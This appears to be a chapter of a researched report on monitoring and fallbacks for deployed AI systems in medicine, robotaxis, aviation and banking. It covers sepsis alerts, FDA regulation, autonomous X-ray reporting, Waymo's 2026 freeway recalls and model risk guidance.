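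Results also depend on whether researchers assess hospital stays or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at three hospitals near Boston, where it ran silently and without local tuning. When the researchers took the highest score from each of 31,951 hospitalisations, using only the eight hours before onset for sepsis patients, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each correct one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one. The hourly results are closer to what a nurse experiences, because nobody knows during a stay which score will be the highest.

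To reduce alerts, Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts about a patient for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. Early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and each one can mute a later, correct alert. A hospital should therefore test an alarm with its muting rule switched on.

Despite the evidence against the first version, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

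### Agreeing changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A maker normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For a model that needs regular retraining, this could mean a new application each time. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified future changes together with the device. The agency's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts. For the invented alarm, they might look like this:

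| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain the model once a year on recent records, with the same inputs and for the same purpose |
| Protocol for making them | Which records to use; a fixed regression set; the lowest acceptable sensitivity; how to release the new version and inform hospitals |
| Assessment of their impact | The risk that retraining makes the alarm worse for small groups, such as dialysis patients, and how the tests would reveal it |

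If a retrained version passes the tests in the protocol, the maker can release it without another application. The plan does not cover a version that fails, a change it does not describe (such as adding a new blood test to the inputs), or a change that gives the device a new purpose (such as deciding who gets an intensive care bed). For any of these, the maker has to judge whether the change is significant enough to need a new application or only needs a record in the maker's own quality system.

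Such a plan works best for changes that the device maker can foresee and control. But many newer devices run on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this company may change the model on its own initiative, and the device maker then has to detect the change. The device maker could do this by running the same test cases every night and comparing the answers.

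### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it should regulate devices that produce text, images or other content. The agency asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, sets no requirements for manufacturers, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

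A device that accepts any question has too many possible inputs for a tester to cover with a representative sample, as Eglovitch (2026) explains in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The paper therefore starts by sorting a device's functions along two axes. The first is how independently a function acts. The least independent functions only give information, such as a risk score for heart disease. More independent ones direct someone to act, the next level act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone. The second axis is how severe the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output.

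Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA ranks some example uses of generative AI. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the device only provides words. A device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. The FDA is also considering whether to rank a function higher when it is for patients rather than doctors, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

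The evidence before sale would come in two stages. In benchmarking, testers would give many prepared cases to the finished product, not only to the foundation model inside it. They would check its medical knowledge, its performance for different groups of patients, and whether it recognises emergencies and reports uncertainty. A device that sent everyone to the emergency department would fail. Results on public test questions can be misleading because the questions may have been in the model's training data.

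Clinical confirmation would then show whether the device works with real patients and staff. The paper lists five methods: tests on past patients' data, shadow deployment, conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. The maker would choose a method to match the risk, and not every device would need a prospective study. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the methods reasonable but points out that the paper discusses how to measure a device against acceptance criteria without explaining how a maker should set the requirements behind those criteria.

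### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before sale

The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorisation and would gain business from such a change, argues for the trade. It says that a study before sale tests one version on one population, months before release, and can cost a small company more than it has. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The second Epic model gives this argument some support, because studies at other hospitals could not have shown that Michigan needed a threshold of 14 when another health system needed 37.

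Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, doubts that the FDA will agree. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. The FDA might also need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive expects the agency to rely heavily on updates from companies, which have a commercial reason to report good results. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that more monitoring after sale could benefit patients and developers, but only with proper enforcement and funding.

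Monitoring is also slow to find rare errors. Suppose a device answers 10,000 patients a week and clinicians review 50 of its answers, chosen at random. By the rule of three, they need 3,000 reviews without a dangerous error, or 60 weeks, to show that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. If the true rate is 1 in 500, they will need ten weeks on average to find the first error, and by then about 200 patients will have received a dangerous answer.

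The trade therefore seems reasonable for functions whose errors do little harm and are noticed quickly, but much less so for a device that treats strokes. Even for those lower-risk functions, the history of the first Epic model suggests that publishing bad results is not enough to get a system withdrawn. The FDA and the maker would need to agree, before the device is sold, which results would restrict or end its use and who would check them.

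### Who monitors in practice

Manufacturers would do most of the monitoring under the ideas in the discussion paper, but the FDA also asks what clinicians and hospitals should do. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce prediction tools without validating them on their own patients, citing a 2025 survey, *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*.

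ECRI, a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, asked 124 people about AI errors over the past year. In results published in August (ECRI, 2026), 31% had seen an output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In response to another question, 9%, or about 11 people, said they knew of an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample was small, and it was skewed because most respondents were managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. The survey also did not measure how often people used the tools, so it cannot provide an error rate. The 35% may be the most worrying figure, since many of these people are responsible for knowing about such errors.

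ECRI has opened its network for reporting device problems, which dates from 1972, to reports about AI. Such reports can reveal a dangerous fault but not how common it is, and staff can only report errors they notice. A contract with the FDA, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026, should produce more systematic data. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of their data on how AI devices perform, publish the results on public dashboards, and test some devices itself. If the 12 months start only after recruitment ends, the full results cannot appear before spring 2028. The results may not apply widely, because the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and hospitals that volunteer for such a project may be better than others at using them.

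Nurses also need to know what to do when a device fails during their shift. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, urges hospitals to decide who has the authority to take a system offline before they buy it. The hospital has to assign responsibility for overriding a single output, suspending the system on a whole unit, and declaring it safe to use again. Schabacker also questions how much protection a required human review gives. If a doctor only glances at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted, the hospital cannot know how many serious errors the doctor catches unless it audits the reviews.

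### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Some developers want to remove human review for easy cases. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and many are normal. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) discuss whether AI could report the normal ones without a radiologist in the United Kingdom. The country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

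British law does not yet allow AI to report X-rays by itself, because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign every report. Nash and colleagues call for regulators and the professions to agree what evidence would justify changing those rules. Even if they changed, data protection law would require hospitals to let patients opt out of a fully automated diagnosis. The UK's medicines and devices regulator plans clearer standards for AI before and after sale. In the European Union, Oxipit has obtained a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale there, for a product that reports X-rays without a human when they show no abnormality. The EU's AI Act will add monitoring duties to those in medical device law.

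To be safe, an autonomous system has to miss very few abnormal images, so it also refers many normal ones to radiologists. Studies report systems that catch more than 99% of abnormal images (their sensitivity) but correctly clear only 28% to 67% of normal ones (their specificity). Suppose a group of hospitals takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 4,000 are abnormal. At 99% sensitivity and 67% specificity, the system clears 4,020 normal images and wrongly clears 40 abnormal ones. At 28% specificity, it clears only 1,680 normal images and makes the same 40 errors.

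While radiologists still read every image, the hospitals can find errors by comparing the system's reports with theirs. Once the system reports alone, they can no longer make this comparison for the images it clears. The 40 patients receive a normal report, and the hospitals may discover the errors only when the patients return with worse symptoms. Nash and colleagues consider reports of adverse events too rare to replace the comparison. The hospitals also lose the radiologist's judgement about what a normal image means for a particular patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal.

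Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images. If they read 5% of the 4,060, they would read about 203 extra images a month and should find about two of the 40 errors. This lets the hospitals estimate the error rate but does not help the other 38 patients. If the share of abnormal images among those cleared doubled from 1% to 2%, the hospitals would need more than four months to audit the 900 or so images that would give them a good chance of detecting the change. By then the system would have missed about 180 more patients than usual. Reading 20% of the cleared images would shorten the delay to just over a month, but radiologists would have to read about 810 of them a month.

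The audit could also help radiologists keep their skills, which may change when AI takes over part of the work, as with colonoscopy. Radiologists who see mostly abnormal images may become less confident in calling an image normal, and trainees need normal images to learn from. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into radiologists' work. If they do not know which images the system has already cleared, radiologists cannot simply agree with it.

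## Self-driving cars and aircraft

In most hospitals, a nurse or doctor can still overrule an AI system before it affects a patient. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so its software has to detect within seconds that it cannot drive on safely and bring the car to a safe state by itself. Car developers usually learn of a crash at once, which gives them an advantage over hospitals, but crash statistics do not include dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody. Waymo, a robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, made a series of such mistakes on American freeways in 2026.

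### Operating limits and the minimal risk condition

J3016, a standard from the vehicle engineering body SAE International, defines a driving system's operational design domain as its operating limits, which can cover places, types of road, weather and times of day. It defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some cars can ask a human driver to take over first, but a robotaxi has to reach this state on its own.

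In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the operational design domain, which gives it legal force. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved a larger domain for the company on 21 November 2025, with new areas that include San Diego and Sacramento. Approval allows the cars to drive in an area but does not guarantee that they can handle everything they meet there, such as a closed lane on a freeway that is otherwise within their limits.

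A minimal risk condition can still be dangerous. A robotaxi in trouble on a freeway could stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or take the next exit. Stopping in the lane is quickest and needs the fewest working parts, but another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Driving to the exit avoids this, but the car's sensors, steering and brakes have to work properly for another minute or more after something has gone wrong.

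### Waymo's freeway incursions

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. As Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director noted before the launch that collisions at higher speeds are more severe, and that construction and police activity can also differ on freeways.

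Both became problems within a year. Waymo described the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and which NHTSA published. A second filing, 26E086, covers the autumn incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, report its contents.

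| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Stopped freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software |
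| 1 October to 6 November | Eight, in which cars entered closed freeway lanes | Tightened the operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November and stopped all driverless freeway rides |

In the spring filing, Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. It changed their perception to address the first possible cause and their priorities to address the second. It also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, improved their response to emergency vehicles there, and gave its remote staff more ways to help.

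The seven incursions on 18 May are an example of correlated failure. All of Waymo's cars ran similar software, so if one car mishandled a closure, the next was likely to mishandle it too.

According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. But Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Waymo spent the month in between driving without public passengers.

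Two separate incidents in November each involved three cars, so their dates are easy to confuse. In *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Kelety (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The incidents on 5 and 6 November fall within the period of the filing's first eight incursions. The three incursions on 9 November came later, three days after Waymo had tightened the limits to prevent such incursions.

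On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective work. To get the order lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The same day, the company suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, including Miami and Austin, where it had introduced them only that year.

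Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and includes a newer generation of the driving system as well as the one in the June recall. Because Waymo owns all the cars, it carries out this kind of recall by changing their software or operating limits, without sending them back to a garage. At the end of November, Waymo had not resumed freeway rides and was still working on a permanent remedy. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

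### Narrowing the limits or changing the software

A limit works only if the car or its operator can tell when it applies. A ban on entering closed lanes is of little use if the car fails to recognise them. A ban on freeways is much easier to enforce, because the car can check its route against a map before it sets off. According to Tiền Phong, the change on 6 November was meant to make cars less likely to enter areas with closed lanes. The difficulty of recognising those lanes may explain why the change failed and Waymo then had to give up whole freeways. Waymo can keep a list of closures that road authorities plan in advance, but the list cannot include a lane that the police closed two minutes ago.

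The broader limit costs more. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, says robotaxi companies need freeways to serve airports, which make up a large part of the potential business.

Waymo also narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, as an interim remedy for their trouble with floods. In the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it said that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it could not cross. The company also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May. Floods are in one way easier to avoid than closed lanes, because a weather forecast can warn the operator hours ahead.

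For school buses, Waymo changed the software instead. Cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again before the lights went out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo installed the new software in November 2025 and filed the recall in December. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the update. The problem therefore continued, but the update may still have helped, because the cars have met many more school buses in the year since than in the months before. Limits would be hard to use here, since a school bus can turn up on almost any street.

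The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November had a narrower cause. In May a car had stopped correctly at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car set off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that the system stopped following the officer's instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. The company had finished updating the software by 6 November. A developer can reproduce such a precise fault in a simulator and check that the new version waits. A failure to recognise closed lanes can occur in far more situations, so passing a few simulated tests is weaker evidence of a repair.

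Driving without incident after a repair is also weak evidence at first that the repair worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars passed 100 closed freeway lanes a day before the repair and entered one in every 1,000, or about one every ten days. If they then drove from 29 July to 30 September without entering any, they would have passed about 6,400. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,100, roughly half the old rate. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 30,000 passes without entering a closed lane, or 300 days. Waymo could shorten this by sending cars to as many closures as possible, with specialists at the wheel who can intervene before a car does any harm.

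### When the safe stop causes harm

On 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and Waymo's cars blocked streets and junctions. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company had to remove them because they could not drive without signals. But Waymo said in a blog post that month that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. The company explained that cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm a decision before going ahead. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood waiting in the road.

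Waymo's explanation seems more plausible, and it suggests that the problem was with the fallback of asking a person for help rather than with the driving. These requests add little work for remote staff when one light is out. During a power failure, many cars need help at once and can overwhelm the staff, as a surge of referrals can overwhelm doctors. The stationary cars then add to the congestion, which causes new difficulties for other cars. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, but the cars also make more decisions without human help when conditions are unusual.

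Stalled cars remained a problem. Disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to the heavy congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The mayor then asked the state for rules on robotaxis at large events and in emergencies. Under state rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies have to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Officials can therefore narrow the cars' operating limits during an emergency, but a car stuck waiting for remote help may not be able to leave in time.

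In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco harmed a pedestrian by moving when it should have stayed still. A human driver had hit the pedestrian and thrown them into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, but it hit the pedestrian and stopped with them underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the road. It therefore pulled towards the kerb, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres).

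Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here, the software selected the manoeuvre using the same mistaken account of what had happened, so the fallback shared a fault with the system it was supposed to protect people from. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay in place after a crash of this kind. California had already suspended the company's permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

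A rule that every car must stay put after any contact would have protected the pedestrian, but it would also leave cars blocking roads after trivial bumps. No single manoeuvre is always safest, so developers need to test how the car chooses a manoeuvre, including when its information about the collision is wrong. They could do this by fault injection, for example by making a simulated car register a frontal collision as a side collision.

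### Waymo's crash record

Waymo does well when measured by crashes. The largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers to appear by 2025 was *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers driving without a human at the wheel through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires and its mileage from the company. They calculated human crash rates from records for the same areas and types of road and vehicle.

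Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that caused an injury, set off an airbag or were suspected of causing a serious injury. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% rarer (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. The company now says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

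Kusano and colleagues worked for Waymo, so other researchers' results are a useful check. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix to be 76% lower than human drivers'. The institute's researchers warned that differences in reporting make the comparison difficult. Robotaxi companies have to report many minor crashes that human drivers never mention to the police, which makes robotaxis look worse than they are, at least for minor crashes. The difference matters less for crashes that set off an airbag, because people usually report those.

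Other objections concern the human drivers Waymo is compared with. The human average includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a car can beat it and still be no safer than a sober professional driver. Waymo can also keep its cars off the road in floods and storms, while the human figures include people who drove in them. The comparison may therefore overstate how much better the software drives than a careful person. Neither objection undermines the claim that replacing average human driving with Waymo's in these cities would prevent many injuries.

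The study covers too few miles to show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, only about 0.6 deaths would be expected over 56.7 million miles of human driving, so even zero deaths in Waymo's cars would prove little. The study also has almost no evidence about freeways, because Waymo did not offer the public freeway rides until ten months after the data end.

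Accident counts can also mislead in the other direction. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

#### How a good average can include a recurring failure

A low overall crash rate and a repeated failure in one condition can both be real, because a rare condition has little effect on the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on every kind of road. A robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles, of which 100,000 are next to closed freeway lanes:

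| | Miles | Crashes expected with human drivers | Robotaxi crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to closed freeway lanes | 100,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Everywhere else | 99.9 million | 99.9 | 18 |
| Total | 100 million | 100 | 20 |

The fleet has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but next to closed lanes it is 20 times as dangerous as they are. If it avoided closed lanes, the overall reduction would rise only to 82%. Someone who watched only the total would probably miss this change, although people working in those lanes would be much safer.

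Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven freeway incursions from 1 October to 9 November. This is reassuring, but eleven incidents are too few to rule out a high collision rate. Even if 24% of such incursions ended in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. The evidence is weaker still because some of the cars entered the same construction zone, so the incidents are not independent.

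Developers and regulators should therefore also count close calls, and compare them with how often the cars encountered the same condition, such as a closed lane. Eleven incursions among 500 closed lanes would be alarming, while eleven among a million would suggest a rare fault, though possibly still a worse record than that of human drivers, who also enter closed lanes. Nobody outside the company can calculate this rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

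California's order seems a reasonable response, since it left Waymo free to carry passengers on city streets, where its record is strong. One objection is that the order may send passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often on the whole. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told a local television station that, according to the data, autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context. But most of that evidence comes from city streets, so it does not show that Waymo's cars are safer on freeways. The risk from the incursions also falls mainly on construction workers, who do not benefit from passengers' faster trips to the airport.

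### Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air

An aeroplane's nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is a landing, which may be hours away. Aviation regulators therefore set operating limits that keep a landing place within reach. An airliner with two engines may not normally fly a route that takes it more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. Flying further requires special approval of both the aircraft and the airline. Aircraft also carry backup systems that let them continue after a failure, whereas a car can often end its trip.

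Some small aircraft can now reach an airport and land without a pilot. Garmin's Autoland system takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it detects an emergency. It then chooses a runway, warns air traffic control and lands the aircraft. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. Garmin called this the system's first use in a real emergency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, first certified Autoland in 2020 under rules for conventional software.

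#### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set targets for the systems of large airliners according to how bad a failure would be:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: the crew has much more work, and passengers may be uncomfortable or slightly hurt | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, and possibly a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
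| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from a rough historical calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided that rate equally among them. They also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

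No manufacturer can demonstrate such a rate by flying. By the rule of three, doing so would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year. For parts that wear out, engineers can combine the measured failure rates of the components. Software does not wear out, so regulators ask for proof of careful development instead of a failure probability. Their demands grow with the severity of a possible failure. For the most critical programs, engineers have to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and to a test of that code.

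Learned systems do not fit this method. An engineer can trace the requirement to lower the landing gear to a line of code, but cannot trace "recognise a runway in rain" to any one number in a neural network. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, 2024) proposes a process called learning assurance. The developer defines the operational design domain, shows that the training data cover it, controls the training process, and tests whether the model performs as well on new data as its training results suggest. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first formal proposal for rules based on this work.

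The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. In the FAA's view, engineers can assess a fixed system during design, much as they do now, but a changing one would need continual assessment in operation. The agency plans to start with uses where a failure would do little harm and build on that experience. EASA's concept paper excludes models that continue to learn in flight.

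Given these targets, a manufacturer would probably not rely on a learned model alone to keep an airliner safe. Suppose a camera system that finds the runway gives a dangerously wrong position once in 1,000 hours. If a separate check against satellite navigation and radio signals missed such an error once in a million cases, an undetected error would occur about once in a billion hours. This calculation holds only if the camera system and the check do not fail for the same reason, and the manufacturer would still need to establish both figures. This arrangement is a form of runtime assurance, in which the safety case depends mostly on the conventional check.

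A fixed model can become less reliable as the world around the aircraft changes. When airports replaced older runway lights with LEDs, which give off much less heat, some infrared cameras that help pilots see through fog could no longer detect them. A learned system could have the same problem with a new type of light or marking. Waymo installed new software on its freeway cars in two weeks in June 2026, although incursions resumed in October. An aircraft manufacturer normally has to show the regulator that a changed version is still safe before airlines can use it. Until then, the practical response is to narrow the system's operating limits, for instance by forbidding crews to use it at airports with the new lights. Pilots can still land there by other means, whereas many of Waymo's passengers lose the faster route until the company fixes its software.

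## Banks and financial markets

Finance has an easier fallback than an airliner over the ocean, because an exchange can pause trading for fifteen minutes and a bank can delay a loan for a few days. However, lenders and fraud teams learn late, or never, whether their models were right, and in the meantime the economy changes and criminals adopt new methods. Trading firms find out within seconds, but a faulty program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone stops it, and its orders change the prices it is meant to predict.

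### Slow answers and opponents who adapt

A lender can wait years to find out whether a loan was a good one, and it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Fraud teams can get some answers sooner by texting a customer to ask whether a blocked payment was genuine, but weeks or months may pass before they hear about a fraud they let through.

Someone with a stolen card can make a small purchase and see at once whether it goes through. Suppose a bank's model rarely blocks payments under £30. Fraudsters who discover this can split a theft of £300 into ten payments of £30. They are deliberately causing concept drift, because small payments become a weaker sign of an ordinary customer. Retraining helps until the fraudsters find the next gap, so a bank that measures its model just after retraining will overrate it. Checking a small random share of the payments the model rates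 as low-risk makes such gaps harder to exploit and gives the bank less biased data.

Credit models have a different problem because recessions are rare. The United States had none between mid-2009 and early 2020, so a model trained only on loans from those years had no examples of how borrowers behave in a recession. Older records include the 2008 crisis, but even millions of loans from it show only what happened in one recession, with its own house prices and government policies.

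### Credit scores during the pandemic

US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April. A model trained on data from the 2008 financial crisis would have predicted a wave of defaults, but governments supported incomes and lenders let people postpone payments. Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19*, found that more than 70 million American consumers had entered these arrangements by May 2021 and skipped $86 billion in payments.

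The share of credit card debt at US banks that was at least 30 days overdue fell from about 2.7% in early 2020 to about 1.6% in 2021, then doubled to about 3.2% by 2024. A lender that saw fewer defaults in 2021 than its model predicted, and adjusted the model to match, would therefore have expected far too few three years later. In a Bank of England survey from August 2020, about a third of banks reported that the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse.

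Student loans distorted credit records for longer. The US government paused payments on federal student loans in March 2020, and borrowers were then recorded as up to date, including many who had been behind. Payments resumed in October 2023, but missed ones did not appear in credit records until early 2025. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2025) reports that the share of student debt recorded as at least 90 days overdue then jumped from under 1% to nearly 8% in one quarter. More than 2.2 million borrowers lost over 100 points from their credit scores, and more than a million of them lost at least 150. About 2.4 million of the newly overdue borrowers had previously scored above 620, which is often enough to get a car loan or a mortgage.

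The researchers measured scores rather than lenders' losses, so it is not possible to tell from their figures how many bad loans resulted. Some of these borrowers may have been sound risks until their payments resumed. But for years lenders had relied on records that left out a common kind of missed payment. A population stability index would have detected that scores had risen, but not that they had become less informative. Most American lenders also buy their scores from the same few companies, so the gap affected many of them at once.

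### Model risk management under SR 26-2

American banks have long had a routine for catching such problems. From 2011 they followed guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), covers statistical models and ordinary machine learning. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

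A bank starts by deciding how much each model matters, which is called its materiality. This depends on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio that relies on the model, and purpose, such as meeting a legal requirement. A model that sets interest rates on £2 billion of mortgages needs thorough testing. The bank may only need to keep a model that predicts branch visits on a list and check whether its use has grown.

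Independent challenge, which the guidance calls "effective challenge", means experts examine the model critically throughout its life. They need enough skill to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Standing is the easiest to neglect, but if the lending department can ignore a reviewer's objections, the review does not make the model safer.

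Developers can also run what the guidance calls out-of-time tests, which test a model on later records than those it was trained on. The choice of test period matters a great deal, as the pandemic showed. A lender that tested its model only on records from 2021 would have learned how borrowers behave when they can postpone their payments.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance allows exceptions when an urgent need leaves too little time. The bank should then limit what the model does or monitor it more closely. In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, Kelly, a consultant and former regulator, sees this as a reason to keep several challenger models running alongside the main one. If the main model deteriorates quickly, the bank already has a replacement with a track record on current cases.

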